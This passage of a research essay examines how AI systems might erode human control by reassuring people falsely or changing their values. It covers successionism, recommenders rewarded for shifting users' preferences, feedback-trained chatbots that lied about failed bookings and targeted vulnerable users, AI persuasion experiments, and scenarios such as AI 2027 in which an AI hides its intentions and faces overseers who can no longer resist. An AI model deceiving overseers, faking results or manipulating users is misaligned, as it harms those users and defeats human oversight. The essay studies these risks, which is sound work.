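Jan Kulveit, lead author on *Gradual Disempowerment*, describes something closer to the changed-values route in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. Kulveit expects versions of it to spread because they relieve a tension for many people who build AI, who know the arguments that it could be catastrophic but also want to think of themselves as good. Successionism lets them see themselves as heroes. Other people may adopt it because it makes the prospect of becoming obsolete less sad.

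The ideas that Kulveit expects these ideologies to draw on would affect different parts of the model. If humans are cruel and irrational apes, or if AI systems are humanity's children and natural heirs, then losing control to AI is less of a loss and *h* falls. If AI's victory is inevitable, resistance is pointless, which works like a higher *c*. People could accept these ideas without being mistaken about what AI systems will do. Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he sets out to explain why it might spread, which doesn't show that it is false.

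Some of these ideas are beliefs, but adopting them can look like a change in values. Suppose Ana cares about every being that can suffer or be happy, and becomes convinced that AI systems are conscious. She would then see much to care about in a future run by AI, so her *h* might fall from 80 to 30, as Ben's did. But her values haven't changed. If someone showed her that the systems felt nothing, her *h* would go back to 80.

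In practice, nobody may be able to show her that. Events will make it clearer whether the chance of disaster is 0.1 or 0.3, but there is no agreed test of whether an AI system is conscious. A false belief about AI consciousness could therefore last as long as a changed value. Ana's belief could also be true, in which case she would be neither deceived nor corrupted, and her values might really recommend giving AI systems more of a say. Kulveit himself thinks it is unsound to flatly deny that AI systems could matter morally. The section "Emotional attachment to AI and taking its side" covers whether long use makes people more likely to hold such beliefs.

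Believing that AI systems are wiser than people is another mixed case. It lowers *p* directly, since wise rulers should make fewer mistakes, and it can also change people's values. Sharma and colleagues found some users who treated Claude as an authority over them, asked its permission for basic decisions and used phrases like "you know better than me". The researchers don't think deference is always harmful, since children reasonably defer to their parents. But a user who defers to an AI system about what matters might accept its claim that human self-government matters little. If they dropped that view on learning that the system was unreliable, the view depended on a false belief in the system's wisdom. If they kept it, false reassurance had changed their values.

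### Which route is easier

False reassurance is probably easier to start than a change in values. Beliefs respond to evidence, so an AI system that controls the evidence can shape them. Carl Shulman, another commenter on *What failure looks like*, quotes an earlier text in which Christiano explains why deception can be easy. If people reward an AI system for what their cameras and sensors show, it can either improve the world or control what reaches the sensors. The real world puts many more limits on the system than the sensor readings do, so faking a wonderful result is much easier than achieving one.

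False reassurance is harder to maintain than changed values. A police force can falsify its crime figures, but a family that has been burgled still knows about the burglary. Whistleblowers, careful journalists or rival AI systems could also reveal the truth. Christiano replied to Shulman that most ways of tampering with sensors would pass through stages that a weaker AI could notice and penalise. In the failures he thought most likely, people avoid such crude deception for a long time. Videos of what the AI is doing still look fine after things have gone wrong, because seeing the problem would require understanding facts too complicated for humans. This kind of false belief is easier to maintain because nothing people can see contradicts it.

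No fact about the world contradicts a changed value, so nobody has to hide the news from Ben. But he may still change his mind again if his friends argue with him, or if he finds that AI control conflicts with something else he cares about, such as his children's freedom. Changed values therefore need no upkeep against new evidence, but the claim that they need none at all is doubtful. Changing a value in the first place is also likely to be slower than changing a belief, for the reasons given earlier about values and attitudes.

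But a lie only has to last until it is too late to resist. Suppose that while Ana is reassured, society comes to depend on AI and her *c* rises from 10 to 30. When she learns the truth, the product goes back to 24, which is less than 30, so she still doesn't resist. In *AI 2027*, humans probably lose their last plausible chance of control in December 2027, a month after the company starts using Agent-5. The AI then hides its intentions for more than two years, but by the end people could do little even if they found out.

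Shulman doubted that societies could stay partly manipulated for long. He thought that if people had fairly trustworthy AI, they would use it to undo most of the manipulation, and that if they had lost the power to do so, they would soon lose nearly all their remaining control. Christiano agreed that AI systems would take over by force fairly soon after the slow failure he described, perhaps within about a year.

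An AI system that planned to seize power quickly would therefore have little reason to change anyone's values. Changed values matter more when people could still take back control decades later, or when no system is planning anything and ordinary products gradually change what people want.

### Telling people the truth

Under the model, researchers could test for false reassurance by giving people accurate information about AI control. Those who then start to resist had been falsely reassured. Experiments on other topics give some idea of how well this test would work.

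In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first experiment, an AI model without its usual safeguards argued for the theory with some participants and against it with others. Those who heard the case for the theory became 13.6 points more confident in it on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told these participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation corrected the false claims. Their confidence fell by 19.2 points, leaving them less convinced than they had been at the start. An experiment with the ordinary version of the model had a similar result.

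Ana behaves this way in the model, except that she returns to her starting point and these participants went past it. Finding out about a deception may also make people warier of the deceiver. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants talked to a manipulative AI agent, some of them through an interface that exposed its tactics during the conversation. After the researchers explained the manipulation to everyone, both groups trusted AI in general less than they had before the study. If Ana reacted the same way, her *p* might settle at 0.4 instead of 0.3, and an AI that had reassured her would face more resistance than if it had not.

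The conditions in Costello and colleagues' experiments were unusually good for correcting people. Participants heard the truth within minutes, from a source that could identify exactly which claims were false, about a theory they had never been sure of. Someone who has believed for ten years that AI control is safe, and has built a career on it, may be harder to convince. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) summarises wider research showing that corrections rarely backfire, but usually reduce the effect of misinformation without removing it. They work less well when they conflict with people's worldview or come from a source people don't trust.

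Attitudes can also outlast the false beliefs that caused them. *Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) found in three experiments that negative political information kept affecting people's attitudes after a correction had successfully discredited it, even when the correction came immediately. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) found that a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or a moral offence still influenced people who had been warned that it was fake.

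So if someone still accepts AI control after learning the truth, their values may not have changed. They could have a leftover good feeling about AI that no longer has any basis. One explanation for such leftover feelings, from *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, is that bad news about a person or group causes a stronger emotional reaction than its correction, so the correction can't fully cancel it. With false reassurance, the first message is good news about AI and the correction is the bad news. By the same reasoning, the leftover effect should be weaker, and the correction might even leave people feeling worse about AI than they did before the reassurance.

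Regret is another possible sign, but someone whose values had really changed would have nothing to regret. Sharma and colleagues looked for evidence that conversations with Claude had led users astray. They found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users who had sent messages written by Claude later said things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no cases of distorted value judgments, but they had to look for these through signs like regret and resentment. Their method would therefore miss a complete and lasting change in values, though it could catch a brief lapse.

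Researchers could get better evidence by measuring the parts of the model separately. They could ask people how likely AI control is to go badly, then ask them to suppose it had gone badly in a specific way, such as AI systems overruling an election, and to rate how bad that would be. Because the second question tells people to assume the bad outcome has happened, a false belief about the danger can't affect the answer. Ana would call the danger small but the outcome terrible, while Ben would call the danger real but the outcome tolerable. A secret vote on restoring human control, with a promise that nobody would lose their job or their AI assistant, would help identify people who were held back only by the prospect of those losses.

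Researchers would need to question the same people before and after long-term AI use, because a single low rating might reflect what someone had always thought. They would also need to check whether related values, such as Ben's views about freedom and obedience in other parts of life, show the pattern that marks a genuine change. Researchers can't tell Ana from Ben by asking only whether people support AI control, as many opinion polls do with AI policies.

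All of these tests require someone who knows the truth and is believed, so they are easier to run now than they would be in either scenario. In *AI 2027*, the people who give accurate warnings are no longer taken seriously, and in *What failure looks like*, the facts may be too complicated for anyone to explain.

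## Systems that gain by changing what people want

Dai's worry about a search for what people like most treats each person's tastes as fixed. But what people see also changes their tastes, so a system rewarded for engagement or approval may score better by changing people than by serving them. Preferences that a system's actions can alter are called influenceable preferences. They offer one route to step 3 of the argument, in which AI changes people's values.

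### How the incentive arises

Many such systems use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The software takes an action, such as showing a video, and receives a numerical reward, such as the minutes someone spent watching. Training then makes the software more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards.

The reward depends on the state, which is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. The state includes the user's tastes, because the same chess video might bring a high reward with one person and none with another. Actions also change the state, since someone who sees chess videos every day for a month may come to like chess. If training adds up the rewards over many periods, an action that brings little reward today can raise the total by changing the user's tastes so that later actions bring more. The number of periods in the sum is called the horizon.

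Suppose a system gets a reward of 0.5 per period from a user as they are, and would get 0.9 if their taste shifted. Shifting it takes two periods, during which the system gets only 0.2 per period because the user is seeing things they don't yet like. Over *H* periods, the system gets 0.5*H* if it leaves the user's taste alone and 0.4 + 0.9(*H* − 2) if it shifts it.

| Horizon | Leave the user alone | Shift their taste |
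|---|---|---|
| 3 periods | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 4 periods | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 10 periods | 5.0 | 7.6 |

The user is the same in every row. Only the horizon differs, and one extra period is enough to reverse the answer. (The numbers are invented.)

The shift doesn't have to be reliable, either. Suppose it works on only one user in five, and the others go back to yielding 0.5 per period. Over ten periods, trying it on everyone earns an average of 5.04 per user, compared with 5 for leaving them all alone.

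None of this requires an intention to manipulate. The software may have no concept of a person or a taste. If it happens to find sequences of videos that change people's tastes, training will reinforce those sequences because they produced higher totals. But the incentive depends on conditions that might not hold. People's tastes might hardly change, the new tastes might be no more profitable than the old ones, or the software might never find the right sequence.

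### When a short horizon isn't enough

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that an obvious precaution, training the system on immediate rewards only, can fail. An incentive is "hidden" in this sense if the system could gain reward by following it but the learning method doesn't lead the system to do so. Changing the learning method can reveal the incentive, even if the goal stays the same.

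One of their tests was a repeated game in which cooperating costs half a point now and adds a full point in the next round. A learner that counts only the current round should never cooperate, and simple learners didn't. The researchers then added an outer layer of training that ran many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate scored better in later rounds, so they were more likely to be kept. Large populations often ended up cooperating, although each learner was still training on immediate reward alone. Another standard method led to cooperation in three of five runs without any outer layer.

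Something similar could happen at a company that trains its recommender on today's clicks but tests several versions each month and keeps the one with the most active users. The company would then tend to keep versions that had made their users easier to please.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which showing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw visited less often. With the outer layer, the recommender predicted clicks better, and readers' interests drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that weaker systems couldn't gain by changing readers' interests.

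The audience changed too, until it usually consisted of one type of reader. A recommender can therefore improve its score by driving away people who are hard to predict, without changing anyone's mind. If a platform's users become more extreme, part of the reason may be that moderates left.

The researchers tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. Because they had built the drift in readers' interests into that simulation, it is evidence about how training methods can amplify drift, but not about how much real readers' interests drift.

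*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared recommenders with short and long horizons on simulated users. Some tastes made these users' choices more predictable, and therefore more profitable. The long-horizon recommender scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for the short-horizon one. But when the same recommendations were scored by users' initial preferences, the long-horizon system got −0.08 and the short-horizon one 1.99. The short-horizon system also pushed users' preferences in the same direction, but less far.

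They then trained a third system with a long horizon and a penalty for moving users away from either their initial preferences or the preferences they would have developed if they had seen random content. Its score by users' initial preferences rose to 6.21. Engagement fell to 5.28, about 30% below the unpenalised version and even below the short-sighted system, so a company that adopted the penalty might see a noticeable drop in engagement.

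Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a system would gain by manipulating users, and they note that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation happens in practice. They also define "preferences" as whatever explains a user's next choice, which they admit is a poor measure of what someone wants in the long term. An attitude to a policy is already some way from being a value, and a taste for one kind of video is much further.

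### Whose preferences should count

If a person's preferences change, the designer of an AI system has to decide which preferences it should satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what follows from each choice. A standard reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) gives the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and ending up in state *s*′. The paper replaces it with a family of functions *R*<sub>θ</sub>, where θ is the person's cognitive state, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change θ as well as *s*. The total reward over time is then undefined until the designer specifies which θ to use at each step.

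The main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to believe them if he did. The first exposure is worth −100 by his original preferences, but once he believes, each further exposure is worth +100 to him.

A system could judge each step by Bob's preferences at that step, which is roughly what recommenders that maximise total engagement do. Over any horizon longer than two steps, its best strategy is still to convert him, because his later enthusiasm soon outweighs his first objection. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences, where the change is permanent. If the average long-run reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, as with the user who yields 0.9 instead of 0.5, a system with a long enough horizon will always do best by causing the change.

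Using Bob's later preferences is worse. Only his judgment after he becomes a believer counts, so the system gains by converting him even over a single step. People often understand their own interests better in hindsight, which is the reason to use later preferences, but the system also gets credit for any later view it can produce. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary chatbot training resembles this, because people rate a response after it has had a chance to persuade them.

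Using Bob's earlier preferences removes the direct reward for changing them, but it can trap people. If Bob already believed conspiracy theories when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing them to him and would pull him back if he started to lose interest. It can also make people miserable. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

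Current AI models already tend to rely on users' outdated preferences, though for a different reason. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 frontier models on simulated conversations spanning months, in which life events changed what the user wanted. All 25 chose the outdated preference more often than random mistakes would explain. The models missed the change because the user had mentioned the event without saying how it affected their preferences.

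Carroll and colleagues examined eight objectives, and each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was too cautious to be very useful. The strictest allows a system to influence someone only if every version of that person would prefer the result to having no system. In Bob's case, the only strategy it allows is to do nothing.

Whether a change counts as value corruption depends on what the earlier self would have accepted on informed reflection. This makes the trap less severe, because someone who reflects might welcome a change they would have refused on the spot. But a recommender can't observe what people would accept on informed reflection, so it relies on clicks instead.

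Shortening the horizon doesn't solve the problem in every case either. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately but erodes trust over time, so a system with a short horizon will use it, while one with a longer horizon may not. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

### Chatbots that learn from approval

Chatbots are mostly trained on short-term feedback. According to *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for language models that serve users' well-being, developers rely on people's judgments of which response is better within a single session. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) adds that existing methods don't penalise harm to people's preferences over long periods. Such training therefore doesn't directly reward a chatbot for changing someone over months, but it doesn't discourage this either. A chatbot can still do harm by winning approval within a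 single conversation.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well almost everywhere. After a few rounds of this training, it lied about bookings that had failed, because users who heard about an error gave bad ratings. It also encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and agreed with even the most extreme political opinions.

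In a further experiment, only 2% of users in therapy-style conversations rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and gave them harmful encouragement, while treating everyone else properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the lies, but the model began talking users out of their trips instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather.

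In most of these cases, the model exploited wishes and weaknesses that the simulated users already had. It came closest to influencing what people want when users were undecided about doing something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of these users went ahead. The conversations lasted only one or two steps. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the model did not become significantly more harmful, so the experiment doesn't confirm that longer horizons are worse.

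Meta, which owns Facebook, has done similar training with real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how it trained versions of its chatbot to attract the heart emoji that users can attach to a message. In live tests with at least a million prompts for each version, the most heavily trained one received 28% more hearts, though they remained rare, rising from about 0.10% of messages to 0.13%. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. That version's helpfulness score fell by 16%.

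This chatbot began saying "bye" four times as often as before, sometimes when the user didn't want to leave, because people often give a heart emoji at the end of a pleasant conversation. Its tone also became more cheerful. The researchers did not test whether users' preferences changed. But the result suggests that a system under pressure to win approval will use the easiest method, and when approval is just an emoji, that method is rarely to change what a person wants.

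A reward for keeping users over months would be different, because superficial tricks might wear off while attachment to the product kept people using it. Han and colleagues suggest retention as a future target, but found that such long-term signals can be much harder to predict. Training for retention would favour whatever made people reluctant to leave. Of all the preferences such a system might alter, that reluctance is the most relevant to whether people would later be willing to switch AI systems off, and it matters most for companion apps.

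Other research since Williams and colleagues has focused on competition for an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful content such as deception or disinformation became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. The most striking increase was in one model's social media disinformation, which rose 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. The other model's rate on the same task fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. The simulated audience kept the same personalities throughout, so the models could not benefit from altering anyone's preferences and instead learned to say what the audience already responded to.

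Recommenders may come to optimize over longer periods. Letting a system experiment on real people for months is risky and expensive, but developers can train it on a model of how people behave. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes one such model, built from the records of 2.5 million users of a Chinese-language platform. It uses a person's previous 150 interactions to predict how they will react to a new item. Carroll and colleagues proposed using such models to detect unwanted shifts in preferences before a recommender goes live, but the same models could also help a recommender learn to cause those shifts.

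### Experiments on real feeds

Social media feeds have chosen content by predicted engagement for years. If this kind of optimisation strongly changes people, altering a feed should have visible effects. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithm to a feed that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw noticeably different content, but their political attitudes, knowledge and hostility towards the other party did not change significantly.

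*Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, reports that in related experiments, showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources or fewer reshared posts also did not make their attitudes less polarised.

One explanation is that these experiments began after the algorithm had already had its effect. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, over seven weeks in 2023. Some had been using the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes, but among the roughly 1,200 people who had started without it, switching it on moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect. For instance, 25.2%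 of those switched to the algorithmic feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after it was switched off. Because turning off an algorithm may not undo its effects, the null results from 2020 can't show that feeds have no influence. But even switching the algorithm on had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

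The Decoder reports that in 2024 Piccardi and colleagues reranked the feeds of 1,256 American X users to hide posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. After ten days, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one had narrowed by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest and longest of these independent experiments, with 9,386 participants over six months around the 2024 election. A browser extension changed most participants' Facebook, X and Reddit feeds, using one of five methods of promoting constructive content or news, while a control group kept their usual feeds. On average, the gap in warmth narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. The overall measure of polarisation fell by 0.03 standard deviations, and the researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge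 of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X, so making users less hostile doesn't always reduce the time they spend on a platform.

These effects are small changes in attitudes and feelings about parties, and none of the experiments shows a change in values. The experiments also test only whether feeds change people, not whether the changed users became more profitable, which is what would lead a system to change them.

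### What could happen over years

Gauthier and colleagues' figures suggest that the effect levels off within weeks, so the shift of 0.12 standard deviations over seven weeks probably would not grow into the very large shift of about 0.9 that a year at the same rate would produce. After seven weeks, 40.9% of people who switched to the algorithm expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment, compared with 33.4% of those who stayed on the chronological feed and 41.0% of those who had been using the algorithm all along. The switchers had caught up with the long-time users, although the comparison is imperfect because these two groups had originally chosen different feeds. Stray and colleagues also suspect that their effects had levelled off by the end of the study, since users seem to take about three months to adjust to a change in a platform.

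Deeper commitments may change more slowly. Political identities could take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks allows, according to the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers on the X study works.

Experiments of this length would miss a slow drift. The gap in how warmly Americans feel toward the two parties has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades. Nobody has shown that feeds are responsible, and the trend began before they existed. But if an algorithm did cause a drift of that size, it would add 12 degrees in twenty years and only 0.15 degrees in three months, which is a tenth of the effect that Stray and colleagues could only just detect with more than 9,000 people.

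These experiments also can't easily measure changes that spread from person to person. Someone with an altered feed still talks to friends whose feeds are unchanged and reads posts by people who write for the usual algorithm. If feeds have changed a whole society, they have changed the control group too, so comparing it with the treated group won't show the full change.

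## How far conversation with AI moves opinions

In experiments, changing people's social media feeds for weeks or months had small effects on their opinions. Conversation had larger effects within a quarter of an hour, though most of the change faded. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional fundraisers, and the AI was more persuasive than any of them.

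### How researchers measure persuasion

Most of these experiments follow the same plan. A participant reads a statement in favour of a policy and rates their agreement from 0 to 100. They then have a written conversation with a partner who argues for the policy, after which they rate the statement again. A control group talks to a chatbot about something unrelated to politics. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards, in percentage points.

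Suppose both groups start at an average of 40. If the first group finishes at 54 and the control group at 41, the effect is 13 points. Researchers need the control group because people don't always give the same answer twice, even when nobody has argued with them.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which humans and AIs tried to persuade 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting the data. Three experiments measured opinions on ten British policy questions, and the fourth measured donations to charity. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a human or an AI partner without telling them which. In the policy experiments, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and six exchanges.

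### AI against human persuaders

The first human persuaders were 132 ordinary people recruited online. The researchers also held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people competed to change strangers' minds, and invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies they expected to argue best and did about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and a typical one had held about 10,000 such conversations at work.

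| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation but became only about one point more persuasive, which could have been chance.

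The researchers estimated each persuader's effect separately because an average might hide a few very persuasive people. The best persuader, a coached debater, had an effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's.

The AI was also better at winning over opponents. Of the people who had been against a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the groups of humans. Some had probably been only slightly against it, so they would have needed only a small shift to change sides.

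Superhuman persuasion means persuading people more effectively than the best human persuaders can. On this evidence, AI has achieved it in written conversations between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested, as might someone the listener already knows and trusts. ("Whether persuasive ability has a ceiling" deals with how much further AI could go.)

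### Length, speed and the number of claims

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. To find out how much speed and length mattered, the researchers matched the AI to the debaters on both, delaying its replies by about 92 seconds on average and telling it to keep them short. The models followed the length instruction only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the target every day until their average length matched the debaters'.

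The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of under two points. People kept talking to the slower AI for as many exchanges as before, so the drop wasn't due to people losing patience and leaving.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI is more persuasive because it supplies more information. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 without the restriction. People's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale, while their ratings of how well it had understood them fell by about 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

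The experiment shows that length and speed together produce the AI's lead. The evidence that the number of claims explains this is weaker, because it relies on a correlation, and long, fast messages might also work in other ways, such as by leaving people less time to think of objections. Even if the number of claims does explain the lead, the researchers can't tell why. Each claim might persuade people a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that works on a particular person. People might also take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

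An earlier and much larger study also suggested that information makes AI persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 AI models argue with 76,977 people in the UK about 707 political issues. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values shifted opinions less than those given the plain instruction.

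Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. Larger models were more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them adding about 1.6 points.

Post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text, could matter even more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were the same size but had different post-training differed by 3.5 points in how much they changed opinions. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would change the listener's mind most, and used it to choose the replies of a small, freely available model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the older version of GPT-4o. So people without access to the largest systems could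 still build a persuasive one.

Most of the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of methods would move people by an estimated 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by an estimated 26.5 points. About 30% of the claims models made using this combination were inaccurate.

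These models don't seem to have persuaded people by lying. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of the study, suspects that a model pressed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing them (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). Listeners are little protection against this, because in the 2026 experiments, people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

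Researchers disagree about whether conversation itself makes AI more persuasive. In the 2025 study, talking to a model was 41–52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. If persuasion depends on the amount of information, conversation may help mainly by giving the AI more chances to supply it.

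### Voters and candidates

Opinions about well-known politicians can be harder to move than opinions about policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for one of the two main candidates in three national elections. Two months before the 2024 US election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Waldron reports that the larger effect was about four times that of traditional advertisements tested in the two previous presidential elections.

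In Canada and Poland the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Americans had probably heard most of the arguments about Trump many times already, which may be why they moved less.

Information mattered here too. In Canada, a chatbot supporting Pierre Poilievre raised the share of participants who said they would vote for him by 7.2 points. When the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence, the increase was only 2.5 points.

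### Opinions and actions

A change of opinion matters less if people don't act on it. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. They compared the AI with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. People who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

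*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which an AI model tried to persuade each of 14,779 British adults to sign a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The conversation raised the proportion who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

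The versions of the AI that changed opinions the most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was close to zero. Of the eight strategies compared in the second experiment, giving information about the issue changed opinions the most but produced the fewest extra signatures, 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others.

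One reason is that the two effects occurred mostly in different people. Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. The AI got these supporters to sign a petition they already agreed with.

This matters because keeping control of AI depends on what people do. An AI system might affect whether people act on their views without changing the views themselves. But the experiments tested only whether AI could encourage people to act, and the actions took a few minutes or cost less than a pound. Persuading people to give up a cause they already work for might be much harder.

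### How long the effects last

The best-known early evidence that AI can change minds for more than a few minutes comes from a study of conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it with evidence that addressed each person's reasons for believing it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later.

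The journal *Science* later published a warning about the paper because the researchers had not consistently applied their rules for screening participants. Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, reports that a reanalysis gave results of a similar size. A September 2026 correction to the data left the main finding in place, with 2,044 people in the primary analyses. Only the first of the two experiments included the two-month follow-up.

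Other experiments support the immediate effect. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found it even when people thought they were talking to a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots reduce such beliefs despite being recognisably AI. *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, varied the conversations in eight ways, and most versions still produced the effect. So the effect doesn't seem to depend on people treating AI as an authority.

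Changes in political opinion fade considerably. In the 2025 study of 707 issues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

Lin and colleagues also estimated that about a third of the change in Americans' preferences between the candidates lasted for more than a month. They based this on how far each person's immediate change predicted their later one. When they instead compared people who heard the case for Harris with people who heard the case for Trump, the remaining difference in candidate preference was about a quarter of the original and not statistically distinguishable from zero. The experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably.

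The longest follow-up so far was in September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again. In the three policy experiments, 2,782 people rated the same policies again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, the researchers gave people a new £1 after about four and a half months and found no detectable effect on how much they donated.

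The follow-up helps answer the common doubt that participants might only be saying what researchers seem to want to hear. Politeness is unlikely to explain a difference that lasts ten months, but it could explain some of the 11 points that disappeared. It is less likely to explain the AI's lead, since people talking to a human had the same reason to be polite.

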